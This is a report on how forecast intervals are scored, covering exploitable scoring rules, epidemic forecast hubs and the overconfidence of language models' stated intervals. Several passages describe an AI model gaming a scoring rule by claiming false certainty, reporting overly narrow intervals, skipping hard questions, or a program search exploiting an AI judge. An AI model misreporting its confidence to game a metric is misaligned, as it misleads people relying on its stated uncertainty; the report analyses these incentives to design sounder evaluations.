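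He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But forecasters routinely tune their models to the metric they will be scored on, which could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing. At least one competing group was partly protected from this because it used the ordinary log score to weight the component models of its system and for most internal evaluation, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes.

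The organisers and several forecasters published a reply about which scores are most useful to public health officials. Supporters of the multibin score had argued that it measures "accuracy of practical significance", since an error of a few tenths of a percentage point rarely matters, and that later corrections to the flu data hardly affect the score. These goals are reasonable but don't require an improper rule. The weighted interval score is proper and also treats near misses leniently, and it agreed very closely with the multibin score when Bracher and colleagues compared 26 flu models.

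Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) report in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* that the CDC changed the rule because of this exchange, and that the contest has counted only the observed bin since the 2019–20 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) used the WIS on a logarithmic scale to evaluate the contest's more recent forecasts, which are of hospital admissions.

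Giving full credit for near misses can reward an AI model for overstating its certainty. Suppose a model gets full credit for any probability it places within 5 points of a paper's rating. If it thinks the rating is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 70, it scores best by claiming to be certain of 65, which is within 5 points of every rating in that range.

### Capped losses

When answers range from 0 to 100, a single bad miss can add up to 2,000 points to a forecaster's loss, so an organiser may want to cap the loss on each question. Suppose the cap is 100, which is also the loss for giving the interval from 0 to 100 and so admitting complete ignorance. A miss can then never score worse than admitting ignorance, so a forecaster who knows nothing might as well gamble on a narrow interval.

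Take a model that thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. It reports a 90% interval that leaves a gap of a points at each end of the scale, so the width is 100 − 2a. Without a cap, its expected score is

100 − 2a + 0.2a²

This is lowest at a = 5, which gives the honest interval of 5 to 95 and an expected score of 95. With the cap, each point of distance outside the interval still costs 20, but the loss reaches 100 once the miss is a/10 points. There are three cases:

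| Where the value falls | Probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the interval | (100 − 2a)/100 | 100 − 2a |
| Outside by less than a/10 | 0.2a/100 | 100 − a |
| Outside by more than a/10 | 1.8a/100 | 100 |

Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding the results gives

expected capped loss = 100 − 2a + 0.038a²

The minimum is now at a = 2/0.076, or about 26.3. The best interval runs from about 26 to 74, a width of 47 points, and has an expected loss of about 74, compared with about 91 for the honest interval. The model should therefore claim 90% confidence in an interval that it gives a 47% chance of containing the value. The interval doesn't need to be in the middle, because 10 to 57 does equally well.

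The same cap hardly affects a model that knows more. For the model whose honest interval is 55 to 75, the best interval under the cap is about 19 points wide instead of 20. The cap therefore does the most harm when the model is most uncertain, which is also when an honest interval would be the most useful warning.

FluSight's cut-off at −10 for the log score was much less harmful. If a forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 8,100, the log score is about −9 if it occurs. A forecaster who reports zero instead loses only one more point in that case, and on average makes up for the loss by moving the probability to other outcomes. For anything less likely, reporting zero gives a higher average score than reporting the true probability. The average gain is tiny, but the rule gives forecasters no reason to distinguish a very rare disaster from an impossible one.

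A different formula is unlikely to help. Diebold (2020) quotes a result by Brehmer and Gneiting that the interval score is the only proper score for central intervals that stays the same when the interval and the value shift by the same amount. A capped interval score also stays the same under such shifts, so it can't be proper. An organiser who needs losses between 0 and 1 can instead divide every score by 2,000, which doesn't change the incentives.

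### Prizes and rankings

Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters want the best expected score. In most contests they want to beat the others, which can require reporting something other than what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

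Intervals have the same problem. Suppose two models share the belief behind the interval from 55 to 75, and the model with the better score on one paper wins. If one reports 55 to 75 and the other 55.1 to 75, the second wins whenever the rating is above 55.1, or about 95% of the time. The first could respond by raising its own lower end to 55.2. Each model can keep improving its chance of winning this way until the lower end reaches the median.

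Some real contestants choose their entries strategically. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run by the data-science site Kaggle, told its staff that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a forecaster could gain this way. They simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 ordinary players, plus one player who knew the exact probability distribution behind each answer. This player finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly, 16.2% when it distorted its forecast on one question, and 17.3% when it distorted two. The last two figures probably overstate the gain a little, because they are the best results from many distortions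 tried in a noisy simulation. The incentive to distort the forecast on a single question was much weaker in tournaments with more than about ten questions, because luck matters less in a longer contest.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better,

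chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't control the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by being honest. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90% and a squared penalty, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

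However, the lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster wins a 100-entrant contest at most 2% of the time. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster wins then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

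With interval scores, an honest model's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% very slowly as papers are added. Suppose one model always gives the honest interval of 55 to 75 and another gives 60 to 70, which scores 13 points worse on average. If the scores are divided by 2,000 to fit between 0 and 1, the honest model has only a 50.3% chance of winning each lottery. It would need more than 60,000 papers to have a 95% chance of winning the prize, while a direct comparison of average scores would need only about 20. If the models don't know or care about the ranking, the direct comparison is clearly better. Sempere and Lawsen point out that lotteries also can't stop people from distorting their forecasts for prestige if a public ranking matters more to them than the prize.

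They also found a fault in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged each forecaster's squared penalty over the time that a question was open. Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year, and there is a 10% chance that the event happens after two weeks and otherwise no chance at all. If it happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. For an initial report of p, followed by zero, the expected penalty is

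0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest at p = 0.74, so a forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%. The site could fix this by weighting each question that closes early by the share of its scheduled time that had passed. Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during an earlier forecasting programme funded by the US government, but other participants voted against a correction.

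### Choosing the questions

Forecasters can also improve their averages by avoiding difficult questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average squared penalty of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if it knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, for example, it should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%.

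For intervals, suppose a model's average score on paper ratings is 25, where lower is better, and its honest interval for the next paper is 30 points wide. If it answers, it will score at least 30, so its average will get worse whatever the rating turns out to be. A model that may reply "I don't know" without a penalty can therefore build an excellent record by answering only for easy papers. Some short-term forecasts require almost no work. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* warns that repeating recent values can earn a reasonably good WIS.

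The obvious remedy is to require an answer to every question. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest filling each gap with the median of the other forecasters' answers. Organisers who can't enforce full participation need to adjust for missing forecasts when they compare scores.

Adding up points instead of averaging them can create the opposite problem. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so they could gain by answering as many questions as possible. One of the site's top 50 forecasters thought that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median. Giving forecasters the median's score on questions they skip removes this advantage, because copying the median then earns the same as not answering.

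A scoring rule can also reward dishonest intervals if the evaluator chooses which questions to score after seeing the answers. Suppose a conference scores a model's intervals only for outstanding papers, those rated above 75. If the model's forecast for a paper's rating is a normal distribution centered on 65, and its honest interval is 55 to 75, it can expect a better score by reporting about 75 to 82. Its forecast gives the rating less than a 5% chance of falling in that range, but the interval won't be scored if the rating is lower. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, the evaluator has to choose the cases without regard to the outcomes.

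Even if every forecaster answers every question, a forecaster has little reason to work on questions with small values, because the largest quantities dominate the average. If the model in the earlier example of ratings and citations always answered 0 to 100 for ratings, it would lose 75 points per paper, but a 30% improvement on citations would make up for that.

A forecaster can game percentage errors by guessing low. Suppose a paper is equally likely to get 50, 100 or 200 citations. The median forecast of 100 has an average percentage error of 50%, while a forecast of 50 averages 42%, because overestimates of small numbers produce the largest percentages. Taking logarithms before scoring avoids this. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes another option, a scaled version of the CRPS that removes its dependence on scale while keeping many of its useful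 properties.

The table lists the exploits and their remedies.

| Rule | Exploit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | Give unlimited ranges on nine questions and a single point on the tenth | Use the interval score and check coverage separately |
| Interval score at a level the forecaster chooses | Claim a lower level | Fix the level in advance |
| Full credit within a tolerance band | Claim to be certain of the middle of the band | Use the ordinary log score, CRPS or WIS |
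| Capped interval score | Give narrow intervals when very uncertain | Remove the cap, or divide by the largest possible score |
| Prize for the best score | Take risks or undercut rivals | Use many questions, or a lottery weighted by proper scores |
| Average over the time a question is open | Exaggerate the chance of an early event | Weight early closures by the share of scheduled time that has passed |
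| Average over the questions answered | Skip uncertain questions | Require every answer, or fill gaps with the median forecast |
| Total points over the questions answered | Copy the crowd on everything | Fill gaps with the median forecast |
| Scores only for extreme outcomes | Exaggerate every forecast | Select cases without regard to outcomes |
| Average over quantities of very different sizes | Neglect the small ones | Take logarithms before scoring, or use a scaled score |
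| Percentage error | Report values that are too low | Take logarithms before scoring |

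## What epidemic forecast hubs learned from scoring intervals

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and by one deadline, so that its organisers can combine the predictions and score them later. The CDC has run FluSight since the 2013–14 influenza season, as *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* recounts. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Two evaluations of that hub cover more than ten million forecasts, most of which contained several intervals. The outcomes nearly always arrived within weeks, so only some of what the hubs' organisers learned about scoring intervals would help with questions that have no observed outcome.

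### A week at the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub handled forecasts of deaths. Each week, teams predicted how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. For each prediction, they gave 23 quantiles, at levels from 1% to 99%, which make up a median and eleven central intervals, from 10% to 98%. Any method can produce quantiles, so the organisers could compare detailed simulations of transmission with simple extrapolations.

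Teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and the organisers kept every file in a public archive so that no team could quietly change a forecast afterwards. The organisers allowed corrections, but teams that submitted or updated a file more than 24 hours late had to declare publicly that they were fixing a coding error and had used no newer data. This applied to 230 of the 3,555 files in the evaluation.

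The organisers added two forecasts. The first was a naive baseline, which predicted no change. If a state reported 120 deaths last week, the baseline's median for each of the next four weeks was 120, and the size of past weekly changes determined the width of its intervals. The second was an ensemble, which combined all complete submissions. At first the organisers averaged the teams' values at each quantile level. From late July 2020 they took the median instead, because a single extreme forecast can't move it far. If five teams give 95% quantiles of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,108 and the median is 140.

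The CDC used the ensemble in its weekly public statements. Once the outcomes were known, the organisers scored every forecast with the weighted interval score (WIS) and checked the coverage of the intervals. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that other groups can now use to set up hubs.

Much of this routine doesn't depend on outcomes. A conference could require AI models to submit quantiles for every paper's rating before the reviewers start work, and archive them publicly. It could also record a naive baseline, such as the range that contained nine in ten of last year's ratings. But the conference would need ratings to score against to find out whether a model beats that baseline.

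### Comparing teams that skip weeks

Few teams forecast every place in every week, and a team that missed the worst weeks of the pandemic would have a flattering average. Cramer and colleagues excluded teams that submitted in fewer than 60% of the weeks. For the rest they used relative WIS, which compares teams only on forecasts that both made. For each pair of models A and B, the organisers calculate

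ratio(A, B) = A's average WIS / B's average WIS

over the forecasts that A and B have in common. They then take the geometric mean of A's ratios against all the models, and divide it by the same figure for the baseline. The baseline's relative WIS is therefore 1, and lower is better.

Here is an invented example with one easy week and one hard week:

| Forecaster | WIS, easy week | WIS, hard week | Plain average | Relative WIS |
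|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 9 | no forecast | 9 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

The plain average makes A look twice as good as B, although B did better in the only week that both forecast. Relative WIS correctly ranks B above A. Comparing each model with the baseline alone would have been enough here. Comparisons with the other models matter when a team happens to forecast mostly in flat weeks, when a prediction of no change is hard to beat.

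The method assumes that a team would have done about as well, relative to the others, in the weeks it skipped. It can't test this assumption, and it can't score a forecast whose outcome is never known. But if evaluators check some of several AI models' answers, they could use the same calculation to compare models that answered different subsets of the checked questions.

### Death forecasts were useful but overconfident

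Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models in 55 locations over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of the models beat the baseline. The table gives results for the 50 states.

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
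| Hub baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |
| Median of all 28 | 41% | 79% | 0.89 |

Coverage and WIS sometimes led to very different assessments of a model. USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes, but its forecasts were close enough to the outcomes that its WIS was 25% better than the baseline's. epiforecasts-ensemble1's intervals had nearly the same coverage as the baseline's, but its WIS was three times as bad, partly because its point forecasts had 2.7 times the baseline's average error.

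The ensemble had the best relative WIS. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. But it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Every model, including those with poor averages, made the best forecast for some place and time.

The typical team's 95% intervals contained 79% of the outcomes, even though the teams saw new outcomes every week and knew that their scores would be public. When an AI model's answers cannot be checked, there is even less opportunity to correct its intervals, so its users should expect overconfidence unless they have evidence against it.

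### Case forecasts failed when cases changed fastest

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, most of them for single counties. Teams gave seven quantiles for cases, which were the median and the endpoints of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals.

Forecasts of cases were much worse than forecasts of deaths. At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographic scale, and coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23%. Deaths are easier to predict because reported cases give some warning of them. Routine health data contain no similar warning of cases.

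Forecasts were least reliable while waves were growing, when people most needed them. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories. Coverage dropped below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks.

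Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. Teams generally predicted too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling ones. The baseline always predicted no change, so its median was wrong in both phases, but it still beat most teams there because its intervals were wider.

An average over all weeks can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 98% of outcomes in four weeks out of five, but only 45% in the fifth, when cases are climbing. Its overall coverage is 87%, which looks like mild overconfidence. A hospital manager who uses the forecasts to prepare for surges relies on intervals that miss more than half the time.

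Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only at turning points runs into the forecaster's dilemma, because nobody can identify a turning point without knowing what came next. The phases that Lopez and colleagues used also depend on later data. Breaking results down by phase is therefore useful for finding faults, but it is a poor basis for awarding prizes.

Better information can improve coverage at these times. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) added measurements of the virus in Virginia's wastewater to forecasts of hospital admissions, and coverage in critical phases rose by 20 percentage points.

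Human judgement improved the accuracy of case forecasts but not their calibration. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) averaged forecasts that researchers and volunteers drew in a web application. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's WIS was 11% better than that of an ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish hub. But its 90% intervals contained only 55% of the outcomes at two weeks and 38% at four. For deaths, the crowd's WIS was 26% worse than the ensemble's. Typically only six people answered each question, so the better accuracy on cases may not generalise.

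An AI model's intervals for paper ratings might similarly be far too narrow for unusual papers. An evaluator can sort papers by how unusual they are without knowing any true ratings, but needs ratings to measure coverage in each group. Good ratings are probably hardest to get for the unusual papers.

### The recorded outcome can change

The hub's organisers announced in advance that they would score death forecasts against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. Those counts changed as states found backlogs, moved deaths to earlier dates or altered their definitions. Lopez and colleagues found later revisions in 17% of the weekly case records they checked, affecting 43 of 51 jurisdictions.

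Revisions to reported counts can greatly change a forecast's score. Suppose a team gives a 90% interval of 100 to 140 deaths and the state first reports 150. The interval score is 40 for the width plus 200 for the miss, or 240. If the state later corrects the count to 135, the score drops to 40 because the count is now inside the interval.

Organisers can reduce the problem by waiting. Cramer and colleagues used the data as they stood on 16 November 2021 and left out anything first published in the two weeks before. They also dropped 11 observations in which a state had reported a negative number of weekly deaths after reclassifying earlier ones. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis of scores by phase without the revised weeks and got essentially the same results, so revisions probably had little effect on the averages. Waiting doesn't help when the definition of a case changes, as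 when the spread of home testing gave reported cases a slightly different meaning.

The hubs scored forecasts against a proxy target. Nobody knew exactly how many people had died of COVID-19 in a given week, so the teams predicted how many deaths a named source would report. Naming the source beforehand made the forecasts scorable, and the same approach works for matters of judgement. A conference could ask an AI model for an interval around the average score that a particular panel will have recorded for a paper by a particular date, rather than around the paper's quality. The comparison is limited because later death counts were usually corrections of earlier ones, whereas further reviews of a paper may repeat the mistakes of the first.

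### Combining forecasts without knowing who is best

Hubs combine forecasts because, as *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) points out, nobody knows before the deadline which model will do best. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If n models have errors with the same standard deviation σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

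σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten models and no correlation, that is 0.32σ. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.74σ, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.71σ.

A mediocre forecaster can therefore improve an ensemble. One of the models that Bosse and colleagues built predicted deaths from earlier cases. Two weeks ahead, its WIS was 22% worse than the ensemble's, but adding it to the ensemble improved the combined forecast at every horizon. The crowd's death forecasts scored about as badly, but adding them mostly made the ensemble worse.

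It seems natural to give more weight to models that have done well recently. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested this on three seasons of FluSight's forecasts of hospital admissions. They gave each model a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS)

using its scores over the previous two, four or six weeks. They chose the θ that would have worked best in those weeks, and capped every weight at 30%. They then combined the forecasts with either a weighted median or a weighted mean. The table shows the WIS of each version for national admissions, divided by that of the unweighted median that FluSight actually used.

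| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Naive baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

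A different weighted version won each season. The weighted means did best in 2024–25 but very badly in 2022–23, the first season. That season, the six-week mean had an average WIS of 9,301, while its point forecasts had an average absolute error of 5,453. A single number's WIS is its absolute error, so the ensemble would have scored better with its point forecasts alone. At state level the weighted versions were more reliable, and most beat the unweighted median by a few per cent. Frutos and colleagues still suggest that the unweighted median may be the better choice until one method wins more consistently.

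This helps with questions that have no outcomes, because an unweighted median doesn't need any. Without a record of past performance, evaluators can't weight AI models by skill, but in the flu data such weighting gained at most 20%, and only for someone who picked the right method in advance. Correlated errors are a bigger worry, because AI models may share training data and habits of judgement. Without outcomes, evaluators can't tell whether agreement between models reflects knowledge or a shared mistake.

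Other models sometimes beat the ensemble, even in flu forecasting. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranked FluSight's ensemble 8th of 32 models by total WIS in 2023–24 and 20th of 42 in 2024–25. The ensemble's 90% intervals contained 86% of the outcomes in the first season and 76% in the second.

### Programs written by AI to lower the WIS

When a computer can score forecasts, it can also search for forecasting methods that score better. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that does this. A language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a forecasting program. ERA runs the program and records its score. A search algorithm then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those that scored well or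 that it has rarely tried to improve, and the language model rewrites it. Scores generally stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

For COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, ERA chose each forecasting period's program by WIS over the preceding six weeks. The chosen programs had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. In a further experiment, Aygün and colleagues had ERA reproduce other teams' methods, combine pairs of them and try ideas from AI research assistants. Fourteen of the resulting programs, including ten combinations, beat the ensemble.

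Both results came from tests run after the season had ended. ERA used data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's teams had only the figures available each week, so later corrections may have given ERA an advantage. The comparison that produced the fourteen winners also covered only three weekly forecast dates, and with so many candidates, a few may have won by luck.

A live season has since provided stronger evidence. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) assessed weekly forecasts from academic, industry and government teams. A Google AI model ranked first for flu hospital admissions, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. Shamsi also helped develop ERA.

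This method depends on having outcomes more than any of the hubs' other methods. ERA can try hundreds of programs because each test takes only computing time and the archive already holds the answers. If every test required a panel to rate a new batch of research plans, the search would be far too slow and expensive. A developer could replace the panel with an AI judge, but the search would then favour programs that exploit the judge's mistakes. The search would also exploit a badly designed scoring rule, such as FluSight's old multibin score, probably much faster than teams tuning their models by hand.

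### Projections for futures that never quite happen

Hub forecasts cover the next few weeks. Officials also want to know what would happen over many months if, say, vaccination reached 80% instead of 70%. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, asked teams for intervals under such assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two levels of one assumption with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

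These intervals can't be scored in the usual way because a scenario's assumptions never come entirely true. A large miss may come from the assumptions or from the model. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these two sources of error.

They first checked whether reality fell between the high and low levels of each assumption. It did for 14 of the 19 pairs they could check. Next they discarded every week after an unexpected variant had become dominant, which happened 22 weeks into a round on average. Among the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week, which they scored with coverage and WIS as if they were forecasts.

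In the retained weeks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of case outcomes, compared with 40% for the median individual model. Its weighted interval score (WIS) for cases was 46% better than that of a naive model that assumed no change, but 48% worse than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which usually used more recent data.

The wide gap in coverage between the ensemble and its members is partly due to how the organisers combined the forecasts. Suppose two models forecast weekly admissions with normal distributions, one centred on 100 and the other on 200, both with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their quantiles gives a 90% interval of about 134 to 166, which excludes both models' central estimates. Averaging their probabilities instead gives about 87 to 213. The hub used a version of the second method from its fourth round, because the organisers thought the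 models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic. Evaluators could do the same when AI models disagree about a paper. The method doesn't require a known outcome, and the width of the interval reflects the disagreement.

Howerton and colleagues also tested their choice of scenarios. If the models were well calibrated and the chosen scenarios were the closest to reality, the projections they kept should have scored better than the ones they discarded. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a projection with less realistic assumptions scored better, so some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons. Choosing scenarios with hindsight may also favour the projections over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions. That would be difficult with a language model whose training data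 include the outcome, because the model might recall the outcome instead of projecting it.

The CDC still publishes projections of this kind, including two for the COVID-19 peak of 2025–26 in *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*, one with a new variant that evades immunity and one without. The agency's broader outlook for 2025–26 predicted that combined peak hospitalisations from COVID-19, influenza and RSV (another respiratory virus) would probably be within 20% of the previous season's. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak was in the predicted range, but the individual diseases didn't behave as experts had expected. Errors about the separate diseases can cancel out in a total, so this success is weak evidence that the experts understood the season.

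The most important quantity in a scenario exercise is often one that nobody will ever observe. The hub's projections helped inform the 2022 decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, officials needed the difference between a future with the recommendation and one without it. Suppose a model projects 1,000 deaths with the boosters and 1,500 without, and 1,000 people die after the boosters are recommended. The first projection gets a perfect score, but the estimate that boosters saved 500 lives depends equally on the second, which can't be scored.

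## Getting an interval out of a language model

The teams in the forecast hubs mostly used statistical models that could produce quantiles directly. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so anyone who wants an interval from it has to ask for one or work one out from the model's behaviour.

### Asking for the two ends

In their benchmark FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues told each model to reason briefly and finish with the two ends of its interval as powers of ten. This method takes one query, works with any model and doesn't require anyone to know the answer.

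The prompt should state the nominal level. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. It answered about 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. A reader can't tell whether that is a 50% or a 99% interval. On the questions in their benchmark, *QuantSightBench*, 68% of GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer when the prompt named no level, and 75% did when it asked for 90% intervals. The average interval score, on a log scale, improved from 11.4 to 7.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about as much.

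The request should also say exactly which quantity the interval is for. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for quantities such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. Their prompts specified that the uncertainty should be about the average, not the variation between people.

Another option is to fix the range and ask the model for the probability that the range contains the answer. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five. Probabilities that coarse would hardly distinguish one paper from another.

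### Asking for several quantiles

Renda and colleagues also compared two ways of getting a whole distribution. In both, the model chose a type of distribution, then gave either its parameters or its 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. An example in their prompt gives percentiles of 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680 thousand dollars for an average home price, so the 95th percentile is almost twice as far from the median as the 5th.

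Parameters are easier to get wrong. One parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of its median. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 for a median of 30 dollars would give a median of about 10 trillion dollars.

The choice made no important difference to accuracy or calibration for the two models in this comparison, GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are both now old. The better reason to ask for quantiles is that they can be scored with the WIS.

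### Models of 2026 are still overconfident

In 2025, Epstein and colleagues tried small, cheap models on FermiEval's 500 test questions. On average, their 99% intervals contained about 65% of the answers. Later benchmarks have tested much stronger models.

Qin and Andriushchenko wrote 1,000 numerical questions from news published between September 2025 and January 2026, and let eleven models search older articles before answering. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) asked twelve models for the effect of one variable on another in computer-generated datasets, where the true effects were known.

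| Benchmark by | Models | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Small models of 2025 | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Best: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Worst: DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Leban and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |
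| Leban and colleagues | All twelve, including GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 39% |

The overconfidence persists. In one apparent exception, a pilot in *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026), 80% intervals for share-price movements had a reported coverage of 81% to 83%. The pilot has only 33 forecasts, three to nine per model, all from one trading day in January 2025. Three forecasts can only give a coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so most of the reported figures can't be simple shares of intervals that contained the outcome, and they aren't evidence for or against overconfidence.

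A model's overconfidence depends heavily on the question. In the news benchmark, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. In the generated datasets, coverage fell from 79% when the data were clean to 29% when the measurements were noisiest. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found that a Claude model's 95% intervals contained all ten true values for a diabetes dataset, but only four of ten for a cancer dataset.

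The wording of the request may also affect how wide the intervals are. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals contained 73% of the answers in the news benchmark, but its 95% intervals contained only 43% in the population benchmark. For the population benchmark, Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a percentage. In a survey report, that phrase usually refers to the error from interviewing a limited number of people, which is about 2.5 points either way for a result of 20% among 1,000 people. The models may have given margins of that size instead of ones reflecting their own uncertainty. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the questions in the two benchmarks also differed in difficulty.

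Larger models did better in that study. Coverage was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. More reasoning had no consistent effect on coverage. In the news benchmark, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but didn't help GPT-5.1. More accurate models aren't always better calibrated, either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a much smaller model on the same 300 questions, but its calibration error was twice as large.

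In the generated datasets, 72% of the misses had an estimate close to the truth but an interval that was too narrow. The typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the truth. In nearly all the failures that Leban and colleagues traced, the model had written a program to calculate the interval, using a standard statistical formula or repeated resampling of the data. These methods account for chance variation in the sample, but they usually leave out the possibility that the analysis itself is wrong.

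### Why coverage barely rises with the requested level

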